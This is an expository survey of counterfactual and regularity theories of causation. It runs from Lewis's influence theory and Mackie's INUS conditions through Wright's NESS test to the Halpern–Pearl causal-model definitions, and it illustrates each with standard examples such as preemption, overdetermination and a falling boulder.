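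The standard objection to treating causation as transitive comes from Ned Hall. A boulder breaks loose above a mountain path and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. Without the boulder he would not have ducked, so the boulder caused him to duck. If he had not ducked, the boulder, already on its way, would have hit him, so ducking caused him to walk on. By transitivity, the falling boulder caused him to walk on. This conclusion sounds absurd, and the but-for test avoids it, since he would have kept walking if the boulder had stayed where it was. The example is one of the threat-and-saviour cases that Clarke contrasts with preemption.

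Lewis collected many examples like this and accepted the awkward conclusion each time. In one, from Michael McDermott, a dog bites off a right-handed man's right forefinger, and the man sets off a bomb with his left hand instead. Lewis concluded that the dog bite was a cause of the explosion. He thought we are reluctant to accept such conclusions for several reasons. Falling boulders generally stop hikers, and we may confuse that general truth with a claim about this boulder. We may also still be assuming that an effect must depend on its cause, even though we give up that assumption when we say that the woman killed the dictator. Historians, he added, trace a chain of events and conclude that its beginning caused its end, without working out what would otherwise have happened.

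The comparison with the assassins is imperfect. The dictator would have died without the woman's shot because a second gunman was ready to take her place. The hiker would have kept walking without the boulder or any substitute for it, because the boulder only put him in a danger that he then escaped.

Some apparent failures of transitivity disappear when the events are described more precisely. In an example from Douglas Ehring, Jones puts potassium salts in a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. The salts do not seem to have caused the ignition. L. A. Paul replies that the salts caused the flame's colour, whereas the flame's contact with the material caused the ignition, so the two links do not share a middle term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the hiker needs a different reply, because the boulder caused the same ducking that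 saved him.

Lewis could not easily give up transitivity, because his treatment of the assassins relied on it. Later theories based on causal models can do without it.

### Matching processes

In 1986 Lewis cautiously proposed a remedy for late preemption. It relies on the idea that causation is intrinsic, meaning that whether a process is causal depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature. Suppose Suzy throws the same rock in the same way while Billy is at home. The shattering then depends on her throw, so the process from throw to shattering is causal. The process that occurred with Billy present matches it, apart from the negligible gravitational pull of his rock, so that process must be causal too. Lewis called this relation quasi-dependence and allowed causal chains to include it as well as dependence.

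Billy's throw does not qualify, because if he had thrown alone, his rock would have struck an intact bottle, and the process he actually began contains no such impact. The theory also handles the assassins in one step, by comparing the woman's shot with an identical shot fired while her partner is at home, so it no longer needs transitivity to deal with preemption.

The merged fires are a harder case. Without fire B, fire A would still have spread through the grass and burned down the house, and the loss of the house would have depended on it. But the flames would have been smaller after the point where the fires actually met. If a rough match is enough, each fire is a cause, as most people think, but if the match has to be close, neither is. Lewis ignored the gravitational pull of Billy's rock on Suzy's, but that difference is far smaller than the one a second fire makes.

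Lewis later called quasi-dependence "a bad idea" and gave five reasons. In the shorter version of his paper, he thought trumping was reason enough. If nothing in the soldiers' brains blocks the Sergeant's order, the process from his shout to the advance runs to completion, just as it would have if the Major had kept silent. With the Major silent, the advance would have depended on the Sergeant's order. So when both officers shout, the advance quasi-depends on both orders, and the Sergeant counts as a cause alongside the Major.

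How much this matters depends on how firm the judgement about the Major is. Collins and colleagues describe a version without officers, in which a neuron receives two signals at once and fires positively or negatively to match the stronger one. When both signals are positive, many people judge that only the stronger one caused the firing. But Collins and colleagues add that people may find it hard to consider such a case without imagining a hidden mechanism that favours the stronger signal, and trumping is much less of a problem if such a mechanism exists.

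Quasi-dependence also has trouble with double prevention, where a cause contributes to an effect by stopping something that would have prevented it, even when no trumping is involved. Suppose an escort pilot shoots down an enemy fighter that would have shot down a bomber, and the bomber destroys its target. The bombing depended on the pilot's action. But if the enemy fighter had been about to receive an order to return to base, the bombing would have gone ahead without him, even if nothing about the pilot, the bomber or the target were different. A radio message that played no part in the process could therefore determine whether the bombing depended on the pilot. Lewis concluded that causation is not always intrinsic. He added that often no continuous process runs from cause to effect in such cases, so it is unclear what a comparison case would have to match. Hall argues instead that producing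 an effect and making a difference to it are separate concepts of cause.

### Influence

Lewis's last theory uses the small differences in timing and manner that defenders of fragile events rely on, but it does not treat events as fragile. It builds on Paul's 1998 proposal that *e* depends on *c* if, without *c*, *e* would not have occurred or would have occurred later. Suzy's throw passes this test, because without it the bottle would have shattered a moment later, and Billy's throw fails it. These results hold whether or not the later shattering would have been the same event.

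Paul's test still removes the cause completely, and Collins and colleagues describe a case, again with neurons, in which removing it would not change the effect. In a version with the rocks, Suzy's rock slows Billy's, which is otherwise just like it. Had she not thrown, his would have arrived exactly when hers did, and the bottle would have shattered at the same time and in the same way.

Lewis's final definition gets round this because it considers small changes to the cause as well as its removal. He called these changes alterations. An alteration of an event is either a slightly different version of it or a very similar event in its place, and Lewis declined to say where one ends and the other begins. Then *c* influences *e* if there is a substantial range of alterations of *c*, none too distant from what actually happened, and a range of alterations of *e*, at least some of which differ,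 such that

if *c*₁ had occurred, *e*₁ would have occurred; if *c*₂ had occurred, *e*₂ would have occurred; and so on.

Whether, when and how *e* occurs thus depends on whether, when and how *c* occurs. As before, one event causes another if a chain leads from the first to the second, but each link is now a relation of influence. Lewis compares the method to wiggling one part of a complicated machine and seeing what else wiggles, to find out how the parts are connected.

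If Suzy had thrown a little sooner, picked a heavier rock or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the shattering would have changed correspondingly, whereas the same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference to it. This is true even when her rock slows his, because an earlier throw by Suzy would still have broken the bottle earlier.

The Major and the Sergeant also differ in influence. If the Major had shouted "Take cover!", the soldiers would have taken cover, whereas a different order from the Sergeant would have changed nothing. Likewise, if Merlin's morning spell had been to turn a king into a kangaroo, a king would have become a kangaroo at midnight, but changing Morgana's evening spell would have made no difference.

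Simon Keller objected with a variation on the story. Both officers shout "Retreat!", and the soldiers retreat because of the Sergeant, who they know has a better view of approaching danger. Any other order from him would not have suggested danger, so they would have obeyed the Major and retreated anyway. The Sergeant's order seems to have no influence, yet it caused the retreat. Lewis replied that we may vary the Sergeant's order while holding fixed the soldiers' thought that this is a time to obey him. But a different order would have removed that thought, so the reply needs a rule about what we may hold fixed. Without one, we could give the Sergeant influence in the original story too.

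Each of the two fires influenced the burning of the farmhouse, because if either had started earlier or burned hotter, the house would have burned sooner or more fiercely. The case of the stone wall with a narrow gap, where either fire alone supplies all the flame that can get through, requires a chain of influence. Weakening fire A changes nothing about the house while fire B fills the gap, but it does change the merged fire in front of the wall. A merged fire too weak to fill the gap would have burned the house differently. If such a weak fire is not too distant an alteration, influence runs from fire A to the merged fire and then to the house.

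Lewis relied on the same kind of chain in an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way. She reads his brain, sees that he will do so without her help, and leaves him alone. If she had read anything else, she would have taken control of him. No change to Jones's initial brain state would have changed what he did, so that state had no direct influence on his behaviour. But it influenced the situation just after the reading, when she had decided not to intervene. Changes to that situation would have changed his behaviour, because by then she could no longer stop him. Lewis therefore still needed chains, which committed him to transitivity and left him with the problem of the boulder.

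Critics have looked for causes without influence. In *Causation, influence, and effluence*, Schaffer imagines that Pam presses a button and electrocutes Vic. Pam clearly caused the electrocution, but the button works the same way however she presses it. If a backup is ready to electrocute Vic, not pressing it makes no difference either. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, thinks Hall's counterexample is stronger than Schaffer's because it lacks even a chain of stepwise influence. Where such a chain exists, the theory gives the right answer, as it does for Jones.

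Other critics complain that the theory finds influence where there is no causation. Suppose Billy's rock arrives a tenth of a second after Suzy's. If he had thrown two tenths of a second earlier, he would have broken the bottle, so his throw seems to have influence too. Lewis answered that when we compare the two throws, we should ignore as "too distant" any alteration that makes Billy's rock arrive first. He accepted that this is vague and hoped that our concept of causation is vague in the same way.

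But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, similar changes to Suzy's throw have to count. A limit of less than a tenth of a second for both throws would work here, but the limit would have to shrink as the two arrivals came closer together. The officers shout at the same moment, so the soldiers might have obeyed a different order from the Sergeant if it had come even slightly earlier. Lewis gave no rule for setting the limit, and it is tempting to decide first who caused what and then set the limit to match.

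The theory also implies that almost anything that affects when an event happens is one of its causes, including the rain that delayed the forest fire and the dinner that slowed the poison. Lewis accepted that delaying an event can help to cause it. In his view, the doctors who treated Ned Kelly's wounds so that he would live long enough to hang were joint causes of his death, along with the judge and the hangman. This is easier to accept about the doctors than about the rain.

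Influence comes in degrees, so Lewis could call Suzy's throw "much more of a cause" than Billy's. Goh (2020), however, uses an example from Michael Strevens to argue that influence does not properly account for degrees of causation, because it does not capture how we compare the events in the example as causes.

The table applies the three theories to the standard examples.

| Example | Common verdict | Chains of dependence (1973) | Quasi-dependence (1986) | Influence (2000) |
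|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination: two merged fires | Both are causes | Both or neither, depending on whether fire B alone would have made the same event as the merged fire | Both, if a rough match is enough | Both |
| Early preemption: two assassins | The woman's shot only | The woman's shot only | The woman's shot only | The woman's shot only |
| Late preemption: Suzy and Billy | Suzy's throw only | Neither | Suzy's throw only | Suzy's throw only, if a much earlier throw by Billy is too distant |
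| Trumping: the Major and the Sergeant | The Major's order only, though less firmly | Neither, unless the Major's order blocks the Sergeant's | Both, unless the Major's order blocks the Sergeant's | The Major's order only, if an earlier order from the Sergeant is too distant |

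## Causes as necessary parts of sufficient sets

Lewis based all three of his theories on the idea that the effect would not have happened without the cause. Other philosophers, and many lawyers, went back to the first half of Hume's definition, which defines a cause by what always follows it. They ask which conditions were together enough to produce the effect, and whether the event was a necessary part of that set. The farmhouse would have burned without fire A. But fire A, the dry grass, the wind and the standing house were together enough to destroy it, and the same set without fire A was not.

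A sufficient set is a group of actual conditions that together guarantee an effect. As Wright and Puppe (2016) recount in *Causation*, John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that the real cause of an event is the whole sufficient set, from which people pick out one or two members to suit their purposes. Mill assumed that only one set would be complete on any occasion. The farmhouse case has two complete sets, one for each fire, so anyone who applies his idea to it has to decide whether both count as causes.

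### Mackie's short circuit

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) starts with a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. They do not mean that the short circuit was necessary, because they know that an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. Nor do they mean that it was sufficient, because the house would not have caught fire if there had been nothing flammable nearby, or if there had been a good sprinkler in the right place.

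What they mean, in Mackie's view, is that the short circuit completed a set of conditions that was sufficient, and that the rest of the set would not have started a fire without it. He called such a thing an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Let A be the short circuit, X the other members of its set (inflammable material, no sprinkler) and Y all the other ways in which the house could catch fire. The house then catches fire if and only if

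(A and X) or Y.

A is an INUS condition when a formula of this kind is true and neither A nor X is sufficient alone.

Mackie's account fits how little people usually know when they name a cause. An investigator can say that a short circuit caused the fire without being able to list all the other conditions that completed the sufficient set (X), let alone all the other sets that would have been sufficient (Y). Mackie also judges sufficiency against a background, here the house in roughly its normal surroundings, so X need not include the absence of every remote event that could have prevented the fire, such as a nuclear explosion that destroyed the earth.

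### The condition that excludes the farmhouse fires

Short circuits can start house fires, but a particular short circuit may have happened in an empty room while a stove fell over upstairs. So Mackie needed more than the definition of an INUS condition to explain what people mean by "A caused P" on a particular occasion. He proposed that they often mean four things:

1. A is at least an INUS condition of P. ("At least" lets in conditions that are sufficient alone, or necessary as well.)
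2. A was present.
3. The other members of A's set were present.
4. Every sufficient set that does not include A was incomplete.

The fourth claim is false of fire A, because fire B, the grass, the wind and the house made up a complete set without it, and it is false of fire B for the same reason. On Mackie's analysis, then, neither fire was a cause. Wright and Puppe complain that philosophers and lawyers credit him with a test that counts both.

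Mackie discusses two cases of overdetermination, a barn fire started by lightning and a tramp's cigarette at the same place and time, and a man whose heart is pierced by two bullets at once. He thought that we would hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death, since our ordinary concept of a cause does not deal clearly with such cases. Neither bullet alone meets his conditions, but the fact that one bullet or the other struck does, which is close to Swanson's later view of overdetermination. Mackie added that we are free to adopt a further rule that makes each bullet a cause.

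Mackie's fourth condition is still looser than the but-for test. Suppose Smith and Jones commit a crime for a gang whose leader would have sent others if they had not gone. The crime would have happened without them, so they fail the but-for test. They meet Mackie's conditions, because the other sufficient set includes their *not* going, and they did go. The woman who shot the dictator meets them for the same reason. Mackie's analysis thus gives the accepted answer about the two assassins, and it implies that neither farmhouse fire was a cause. It also implies that when three people vote for a motion that needs two votes, none of their votes is a cause, since the other two are sufficient.

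### The NESS test

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré published a version without the fourth condition in *Causation in the Law* (1959), six years before Mackie's paper. They observed that a condition may be necessary only in the sense that a sufficient set would be incomplete without it, and they accepted that several sets could be complete at once. The passage drew little attention because most of the book is about why people single out one relevant factor as "the" cause. Richard Wright, an American legal scholar, revived the idea in 1985 and named it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Ingeborg Puppe, a German scholar of criminal law, had reached much the same test in 1980 without having read Hart and Honoré.

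In the full version that Wright (2001) gives in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, a condition contributed to an outcome if and only if some set of existing conditions was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without that condition. "Without" here means removing the condition from the set, not imagining that it never occurred. To test fire A, we take the set containing fire A, oxygen, fuel along the route, the lack of a downpour and a house to burn. If we remove fire A, the remaining conditions do not guarantee that the house burns down, because fire B, though also burning, is not in the set. Fire A was therefore a cause. By the same test, using a set with fire B in place of fire A, fire B was a cause too.

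The test also excludes irrelevant details. If the woman who lit fire A had a pink ribbon in her hair, the ribbon is not a cause, because any sufficient set that includes it would be sufficient without it. Where only one sufficient set was complete and no backup would have completed another, the NESS test gives the same answers as the but-for test. Both tests therefore treat countless absences as causes of a train collision, including, in one critic's example, the fact that Bill Gates was not supervising the switchman.

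When three people vote for a motion that needs two votes to pass, no single vote is necessary or sufficient, so neither the but-for test nor the rule that a cause must be sufficient counts any vote as a cause. Under the NESS test, each vote is a cause because it is a necessary part of a set of two votes that is sufficient to pass the motion.

Pollution cases have the same structure with larger numbers. Seven factories each discharge one unit of waste into a river, and it takes five units to kill the fish. If any one factory had discharged nothing, the other six would still have killed them, so no factory's discharge is a but-for cause. But any one factory and any four of the others form a sufficient set, and removing that factory leaves only four units, which are not enough. Each factory belongs to 15 of the 21 possible sets of five, and being necessary to one sufficient set is enough to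 make it a cause.

A New York court faced a real case of this kind in *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), in which 26 mill owners fouled a creek with discharges that were each too small to do harm on their own. The court reasoned: "No one defendant caused that injury. All of the defendants did cause it." Wright reads the decision as finding that each mill contributed, and approves of it, although the court's words, taken literally, are closer to collectivism. Collectivists call the group of events the cause, whereas Wright uses the group to show that each event in it was a cause.

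Some critics object that choosing five factories out of seven means pretending that the other two did not exist. Wright and Puppe answer that leaving a factory off the list does not imply that it did not exist. We still have to consider the other two, in case they did something that stopped the chosen set from being complete. For example, if one of them had released a chemical that neutralised the waste, five units might not have been sufficient.

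### A large discharge beside a small one

Now suppose that one factory discharges five units and its neighbour discharges one. The large discharge is a cause under every test so far. The small one seems to fail the NESS test, because it is not sufficient alone and is unnecessary in any set that includes all five units from the first factory.

Wright thinks the small discharge was also a cause. The large factory discharged five units, so it discharged at least four. The set of "at least four units from the large factory" and "one unit from the small factory" is sufficient, but would not be without the small factory's unit. He argues that it makes no physical difference who supplied which units. If six factories had released one unit each, all of them would have been causes, and the fish would have been exposed to the same waste. Courts generally refuse to impose liability for a trivial contribution,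 but for reasons other than causation.

Puppe disagrees, even in the article she wrote with Wright. She thinks the phrase "at least" belongs in the law of nature, which states that at least five units kill the fish. The large discharge satisfies that law by itself, but the small one never could, so it was not a cause.

If a man bled to death from a chest wound and a cut on the arm, people would presumably disagree about whether the cut was a cause of his death. The cut passes the NESS test if we may describe the chest wound as causing at least a certain loss of blood, and fails otherwise. If he was also sunburnt, the sunburn fails either way because it caused no blood loss, so the test at least explains why people argue about the cut and not about the sunburn.

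Wright's method needs some limit on how far we may weaken the description of a condition. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) replace all the conditions that produced a basement fire with the weaker claim that either those conditions were present or the householder was not wearing a blue shirt. This claim is true, but it does not guarantee a fire. Combined with the fact that he was wearing a blue shirt, it implies that the conditions were present and the basement burned, so his wearing the shirt counts as a necessary element of a sufficient set.

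Fumerton and Kress would exclude any set in which a logical part of one member is sufficient by itself. This rules out the shirt. But "at least four units" can also be written as "exactly four units, or five or more", and five or more units are sufficient by themselves. Whether the small factory counts as a cause would then depend on the wording.

The philosophical manuscript *Causation* objects that Mackie's account depends on wording, which an account of causation shouldn't do. It asks instead whether the laws of nature allow any situation in which the whole set is present and the effect depends on the fact in question. This seems to separate the two cases. The large factory could have discharged exactly four units, and then the deaths of the fish would have depended on the small factory. The conditions that lit the basement would have lit it whatever the householder was wearing. The proposal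 brings back the but-for test, but only to decide which members of a set are relevant.

Wright has also proposed a simpler way to apply his test. The law of nature must list only necessary conditions, and any actual event that was part of what satisfied the law is a cause, even if there was more than enough to satisfy it. This is useful when several fires or discharges of unknown size combine, because nobody has to work out which of them were needed in which set.

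### The fire that came too late

Suppose fire A burns a house down at three o'clock and fire B arrives at four. Wright argues that only fire A is a cause under the NESS test, because the causal law about fires destroying houses requires the house to be standing when the fire arrives. That condition is met for fire A but not for fire B, so only fire A belongs to a complete sufficient set. A careless version of the test might leave the condition out and count fire B as a cause, since fire B would have been enough to destroy the house if it had come first.

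Billy's throw fails for the same reason, since his set lacks an intact bottle. Wright and Puppe use the example of a woman who drinks a poison that has no antidote and is beheaded before it takes effect. The poison guaranteed that she would be dead by the evening, but the beheading caused her death, because all the steps in death by beheading took place and some of the steps in death by poisoning did not. Unlike Lewis's theory of influence, this explanation does not depend on comparing small changes to the two events, and it holds even if the poison would have killed her at the very same moment.

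Fumerton and Kress think that Wright is not entitled to this answer. They discuss a ship that cannot reach its port because a collapsed bridge blocks the river. Further upriver, a second bridge has also collapsed. Wright holds that the second collapse did not cause the ship's failure to arrive, because the ship never got that far. But the second bridge has collapsed across the channel, the ship is below it, and there is no other route to the port. Given what ships can and cannot do, these three facts guarantee that the ship will not arrive, and the other two would not guarantee it without the second collapse. The ship's reaching the second bridge is not among them.

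By the same reasoning, the late fire is a cause. A fire that sweeps across a field at four o'clock guarantees that no wooden house will be standing there at five, whether or not one was there at four. The sufficient set therefore does not need to include a standing house.

### What "sufficient" has to mean

Fumerton and Kress trace the difficulty to two meanings of "sufficient". Conditions are lawfully sufficient for a fact if that fact follows from them and the laws of nature. This relation can hold without causation, and even from effect to cause. The length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun together determine the pole's height, but the shadow does not cause the pole to be that tall. In the right circumstances, a falling barometer is lawfully sufficient for a storm it does not cause. Together with the other conditions in its set, the collapse of the second bridge is lawfully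 sufficient for the ship's failure to arrive.

To exclude the second bridge, Wright has to mean that the set was *causally* sufficient. Otherwise, the NESS test counts preempted backups as causes. Fumerton and Kress object that requiring causal sufficiency comes close to defining causation in terms of itself.

Wright thanked them for pointing out that he needed to be more explicit, and replied that he had always meant causal sufficiency. He gave a fuller definition in 2011, which Beckers (2020) quotes in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*. On this definition, a causal law lists conditions that together immediately produce an outcome, and it includes no unnecessary conditions. It runs only from the conditions to the outcome, which excludes the shadow. The word "immediately" excludes the second bridge, because a collapsed bridge stops a ship only when the ship reaches it.

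This reply makes the test workable but does not remove the circularity. Wright explains the direction of a causal law by saying that the conditions cause the outcome and not the other way round, so someone who lacked the concept of a cause could not learn it from his account. But a court already knows in general how fires destroy houses. It needs to know whether this fire destroyed this house, and the NESS test is not circular for that purpose. Fumerton and Kress themselves accept that an account based on causal sufficiency could still be valuable. In *Dialogues on Causation with Stapleton*, Wright continues to defend the test against the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, who until recently had accepted it.

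The NESS test gives a clear answer only if the laws it relies on are clear. When the Major and the Sergeant both shout "Advance!", the sufficient set containing the Sergeant's order is complete if soldiers obey a sergeant unless a superior orders something *different*, but not if they obey a sergeant only when no superior gives any order. Both rules predict that the soldiers will advance. Someone who is unsure whether the Sergeant's order was a cause may be unsure which rule the soldiers were following, and the NESS test cannot settle that.

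Fumerton and Kress also object that nothing is sufficient for an outcome that depends on chance. Suppose someone plants a bomb that will go off when a particular radioactive atom decays, which could take a minute or two thousand years. It explodes after five minutes. Planting the bomb did not guarantee the explosion, or even make it likely within the owner's lifetime, yet it was obviously a cause. The but-for test gives the right answer here. But if a neighbour had also planted an ordinary bomb due to go off a few minutes later, both tests would fail.

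Wright could reply that the decay itself belongs in the set, since the bomb is certain to explode once the atom has decayed. This seems to answer the example, including the two-bomb version. The reply does not help if chance lies between the candidate cause and its effect. Suppose a dose of radiation raises the chance that a cell will turn cancerous, and the cell does. No later event can complete the set, because the next event is the effect. Wright and Puppe maintain that their account still applies in a world only partly governed by chance, but this kind of case requires a condition weaker than sufficiency.

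### The test in causal models

Several researchers have tried to state the NESS test in causal models, where an equation such as E = A or B takes the place of a causal law. Beckers finds faults in the earlier attempts. In Baldwin and Neufeld's 2004 version, rewriting an equation in a logically equivalent form could change which events counted as causes. If the assassin loses her nerve and her partner shoots the dictator, Halpern's 2008 version does not count the partner's shot as a cause, although the death depends on it.

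Beckers calls a set of actual values sufficient for an effect if the effect's equation gives that result whatever values the other variables take. An event is a direct cause if it belongs to a sufficient set that would not be sufficient without it. It is a cause if a chain of direct causes leads from it to the effect. Each farmhouse fire is a direct cause because it is sufficient by itself to make "A or B" true, and the empty set is not sufficient.

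For Suzy and Billy, Beckers borrows a model that includes whether each rock hits the bottle:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws and not Suzy hits

Bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

A chain runs from Suzy's throw, through her hit, to the shattering, but none runs from Billy's throw to the shattering because his rock never hits. The missing bottle in Wright's explanation is represented here by a variable with the value "no".

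Relying on chains brings back the problem of the hiker who ducks under a falling boulder. He ducks if the boulder falls, and he walks on if he ducks or if no boulder falls. A chain leads from the boulder through the ducking to his walking on, so the boulder counts as a cause of his walking on. Beckers uses equations of this form to show that NESS causes need not make any difference. The definition also counts Suzy's failure to throw as a cause of the shattering when she stays at home, because her rock then does not hit and so Billy's does. Beckers finds this result unacceptable.

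Beckers and Joost Vennekens had earlier added a but-for element, under which an event is a cause only if its absence would not also have been a NESS cause of the same effect. This excludes the boulder and Suzy's staying at home. Unfortunately, it also excludes her throw and the assassin's shot, since in each case the backup would otherwise have brought about the effect. This is why they were the two dissenters about preemption.

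Under his revised definition, the counterfactual NESS or CNESS definition, an event that leads to the effect by some route is a cause unless its absence would have led to the effect by the same route or part of it. The woman's shot kills the dictator directly. If she had not fired, he would have died through her partner, who is not on that route, so her shot was a cause. Suzy's throw is a cause for the same reason. The boulder is not a cause of the hiker's walking on. It led to his walking on through his ducking, and without it he would have walked on directly, which is the same route without the ducking.

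CNESS gives the usual verdicts on the fires, the assassins, the rocks and the boulder, which none of Lewis's theories does in all four cases. It does not settle the argument between Wright and Puppe, because its verdict on the small factory depends on how the river is modelled. If a model has one variable for the large factory's discharge, its value of five units is sufficient, and the small factory is not a cause. If the model has a separate variable for each unit, the small factory's unit and any four of the others form a set that is sufficient only with that unit included, so the small factory is a cause.

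The choice of variables matters just as much for the late fire. In a model with variables only for fire A, fire B and the house, the equation is still E = A or B, and both fires count as causes. The modeller has to know that a fire can destroy only a house that is still standing, and add a variable for that. Beckers accepts that the equations describe mechanisms we already take to be causal, so his definition, like Wright's, uses general causal knowledge to reach verdicts about particular events. The better-known definitions by Halpern and Judea Pearl start from the same kind of equations but test for dependence instead of sufficiency.

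## Testing dependence while other facts are held fixed

People who say that Suzy broke the bottle can usually give the reason that her rock hit it and Billy's did not. Suppose we hold part of that reason fixed, that Billy's rock did not hit, and imagine that Suzy never threw. The bottle then survives, so the shattering depends on her throw when we hold that fact fixed.

Since about 2000, philosophers and computer scientists have built several definitions of causation that test dependence while holding other facts fixed. They use causal models to state the rule for which facts we may hold fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these models are now the most popular way to spell out the relation between causation and counterfactuals.

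### Variables, equations and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and equations. A variable represents something that could have turned out differently, such as whether Suzy throws, and often its only values are 1 for yes and 0 for no. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl 2008, first published in a journal in 2005) distinguishes two kinds of variable. Exogenous variables form the background, such as the dryness of the grass or an arsonist's state of mind, and the modeller takes their values as given. Every other variable is endogenous and has its own equation, which determines its value from those of other variables. No variable may influence itself through a loop, so anyone who knows the exogenous values can calculate the rest by solving the equations in order.

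In the farmhouse equation, E = A or B, the right-hand side determines the left, not the reverse. Starting a fire changes what happens to the house, but saving the house with a sprinkler does not put out the fires in the field. Halpern and Pearl compare the equals sign to assignment in a computer program.

Each equation represents a separate mechanism, so we can suspend one and leave the others working. To intervene on a variable, we delete its equation, set the variable to the value we want, and recalculate the other variables from their own equations. If we set Lewis's barometer to "does not fall", we delete only the barometer's equation, so the storm still arrives. Lewis needed a rule against backtracking to get this answer, but here it follows from the definition of an intervention.

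Like the NESS test, a causal model relies on general causal knowledge to determine what caused a particular fire. Halpern and Pearl deny that this is circular, because they are not trying to reduce causation to something else.

Only endogenous variables can be causes, so the verdicts also depend on what the modeller leaves in the background. If a model of a burning match has no variable for oxygen, oxygen cannot be a cause of the flame. Someone studying fires on Mount Everest would give oxygen its own variable, and then it might well be a cause. Leaving oxygen out answers the objection that the but-for test counts it as a cause of every fire, but only because the modeller has already decided that it is not worth discussing.

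### Suzy and Billy in five equations

Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, use the model of the two throws that Beckers borrowed, and write out an equation for each throw as well. The background settles what each child decides, and the five equations are:

Suzy throws = Suzy decides to throw

Billy throws = Billy decides to throw

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws and not Suzy hits

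Bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

"Billy hits" means that his rock strikes the intact bottle, so the fourth equation includes "not Suzy hits". The table shows how each intervention affects the variables.

| Intervention | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Suzy hits | Billy hits | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | yes | yes | yes | no | shatters |
| Remove Suzy's throw | no | yes | no | yes | shatters |
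| Remove Suzy's throw and hold fixed that Billy's rock does not hit | no | yes | no | no | survives |
| Remove Billy's throw | yes | no | yes | no | shatters |
| Remove Billy's throw and hold fixed that Suzy's rock hits | yes | no | yes | no | shatters |

If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so the but-for test does not count her throw as a cause. If we remove her throw but hold "Billy hits" at its actual value of "no", the bottle survives, so under that condition the shattering depends on her throw.

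Holding actual facts fixed never makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw. Without his throw, the bottle would survive only if Suzy's rock missed, but her rock did hit, so holding the facts fixed can only keep it hitting. Billy's rock did not hit, and holding that fact fixed makes the shattering depend on Suzy's throw.

The imagined scene is odd, since Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and his rock does not hit it. The intervention breaks the fourth equation, much as Lewis's small miracle breaks a law of nature. Halpern and Pass admit that holding facts fixed may look ad hoc, and they defend it with a case that does not involve preemption. Suppose that an applicant's gender affects a loan decision in two ways, through salary and through the lender's view of how reliable men and women are. Someone might regard only the influence of salary as legitimate. To isolate that influence,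 we hold the lender's view of the applicant's reliability at its actual value and ask whether a change of gender would still change the decision.

The same step works for the two assassins if we hold fixed that the woman's partner did not fire. It therefore handles both early and late preemption, whereas chains of dependence worked only for the assassins.

A cruder model has only three endogenous variables and the equation

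Bottle shatters = Suzy throws or Billy throws.

This is the same equation as in the farmhouse case, and it cannot distinguish Suzy from Billy. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, argues that a model has to include whatever makes us think Suzy was the cause, namely that her rock was the one that hit. The five equations assume that her rock arrives first. But he notes that the background conditions could determine whose rock arrives first, or separate variables could record whether the bottle has shattered at each moment, without essentially changing the analysis.

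### Active and weakly active routes

Christopher Hitchcock, an American philosopher, turned the idea into a definition in 2001. A route is a sequence of variables, each of which appears in the equation for the next. A route from cause to effect is active if the effect depends on the cause when we hold every variable that lies between them but off the route at its actual value.

One route runs from Suzy's throw through her hit to the shattering. Another runs from her throw through her hit and then Billy's hit to the shattering. To test the first route, we hold "Billy hits" at "no", since that variable is only on the second. The shattering then depends on Suzy's throw, so the first route is active. Billy's throw has a single route to the shattering, through his own hit. No other variable lies between them, so there is nothing to hold fixed, and the shattering does not depend on his throw.

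This definition makes neither fire a cause of the farmhouse's destruction, since there is nothing between either fire and the house to hold fixed. Hitchcock therefore also defined weakly active routes, for which we may set variables off the route to values they did not actually have, as long as this changes nothing on the route. We may remove fire B, because fire A still burns and the house is still destroyed. The destruction then depends on fire A, so the route from fire A is weakly active.

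The restriction keeps Billy's throw from counting as a cause. Setting "Suzy hits" to "no" would make the shattering depend on his throw, but it would also make his rock hit, which changes a variable on the route from his throw to the shattering.

### The Halpern–Pearl conditions

Halpern and Pearl published a definition of cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. All three versions have three conditions.

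- AC1: the candidate cause and the effect both occurred.
- AC2: the effect depends on the candidate when we set certain other variables in a permitted way.
- AC3: the candidate is minimal, so no part of it satisfies the first two conditions alone.

AC3 keeps out irrelevant additions such as the farmer's sneeze. The versions differ only in AC2. Let X be the candidate, with actual value x, and let W be the other variables that we set by hand. In all three versions, there must be some other value x′ for X, and some values w for W, such that

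if we set X to x′ and W to w, the effect does not occur.

The 2001 and 2005 definitions allowed w to be any values. On its own, this would make Billy's throw a cause, because the bottle depends on it when Suzy doesn't throw. Halpern and Pearl therefore added a second part to AC2. With W set to w and X back at its actual value, the effect must still occur, even if we also return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this requirement. If Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and "Billy hits" is returned to its actual value of "no", the bottle survives.

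In one example, a man loads a gun for a second man, who does not shoot, while a third man loads his own gun and kills a prisoner. The 2001 version, strangely, counts loading the unused gun as a cause of the death, because the death depends on it if we imagine that the second man shoots and the third does not. The 2005 version requires the effect to still occur when we make only some of these changes. If we stop the third man and the second still does not shoot, the prisoner lives, so loading the unused gun is not a cause.

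In 2015 Halpern simplified the definition by requiring w to be the actual values of the variables in W. The second part of AC2 then becomes unnecessary, because the effect is bound to occur when X and W all have their actual values. Suzy's throw passes the test because Billy's rock did not in fact hit, so we can hold that fact fixed.

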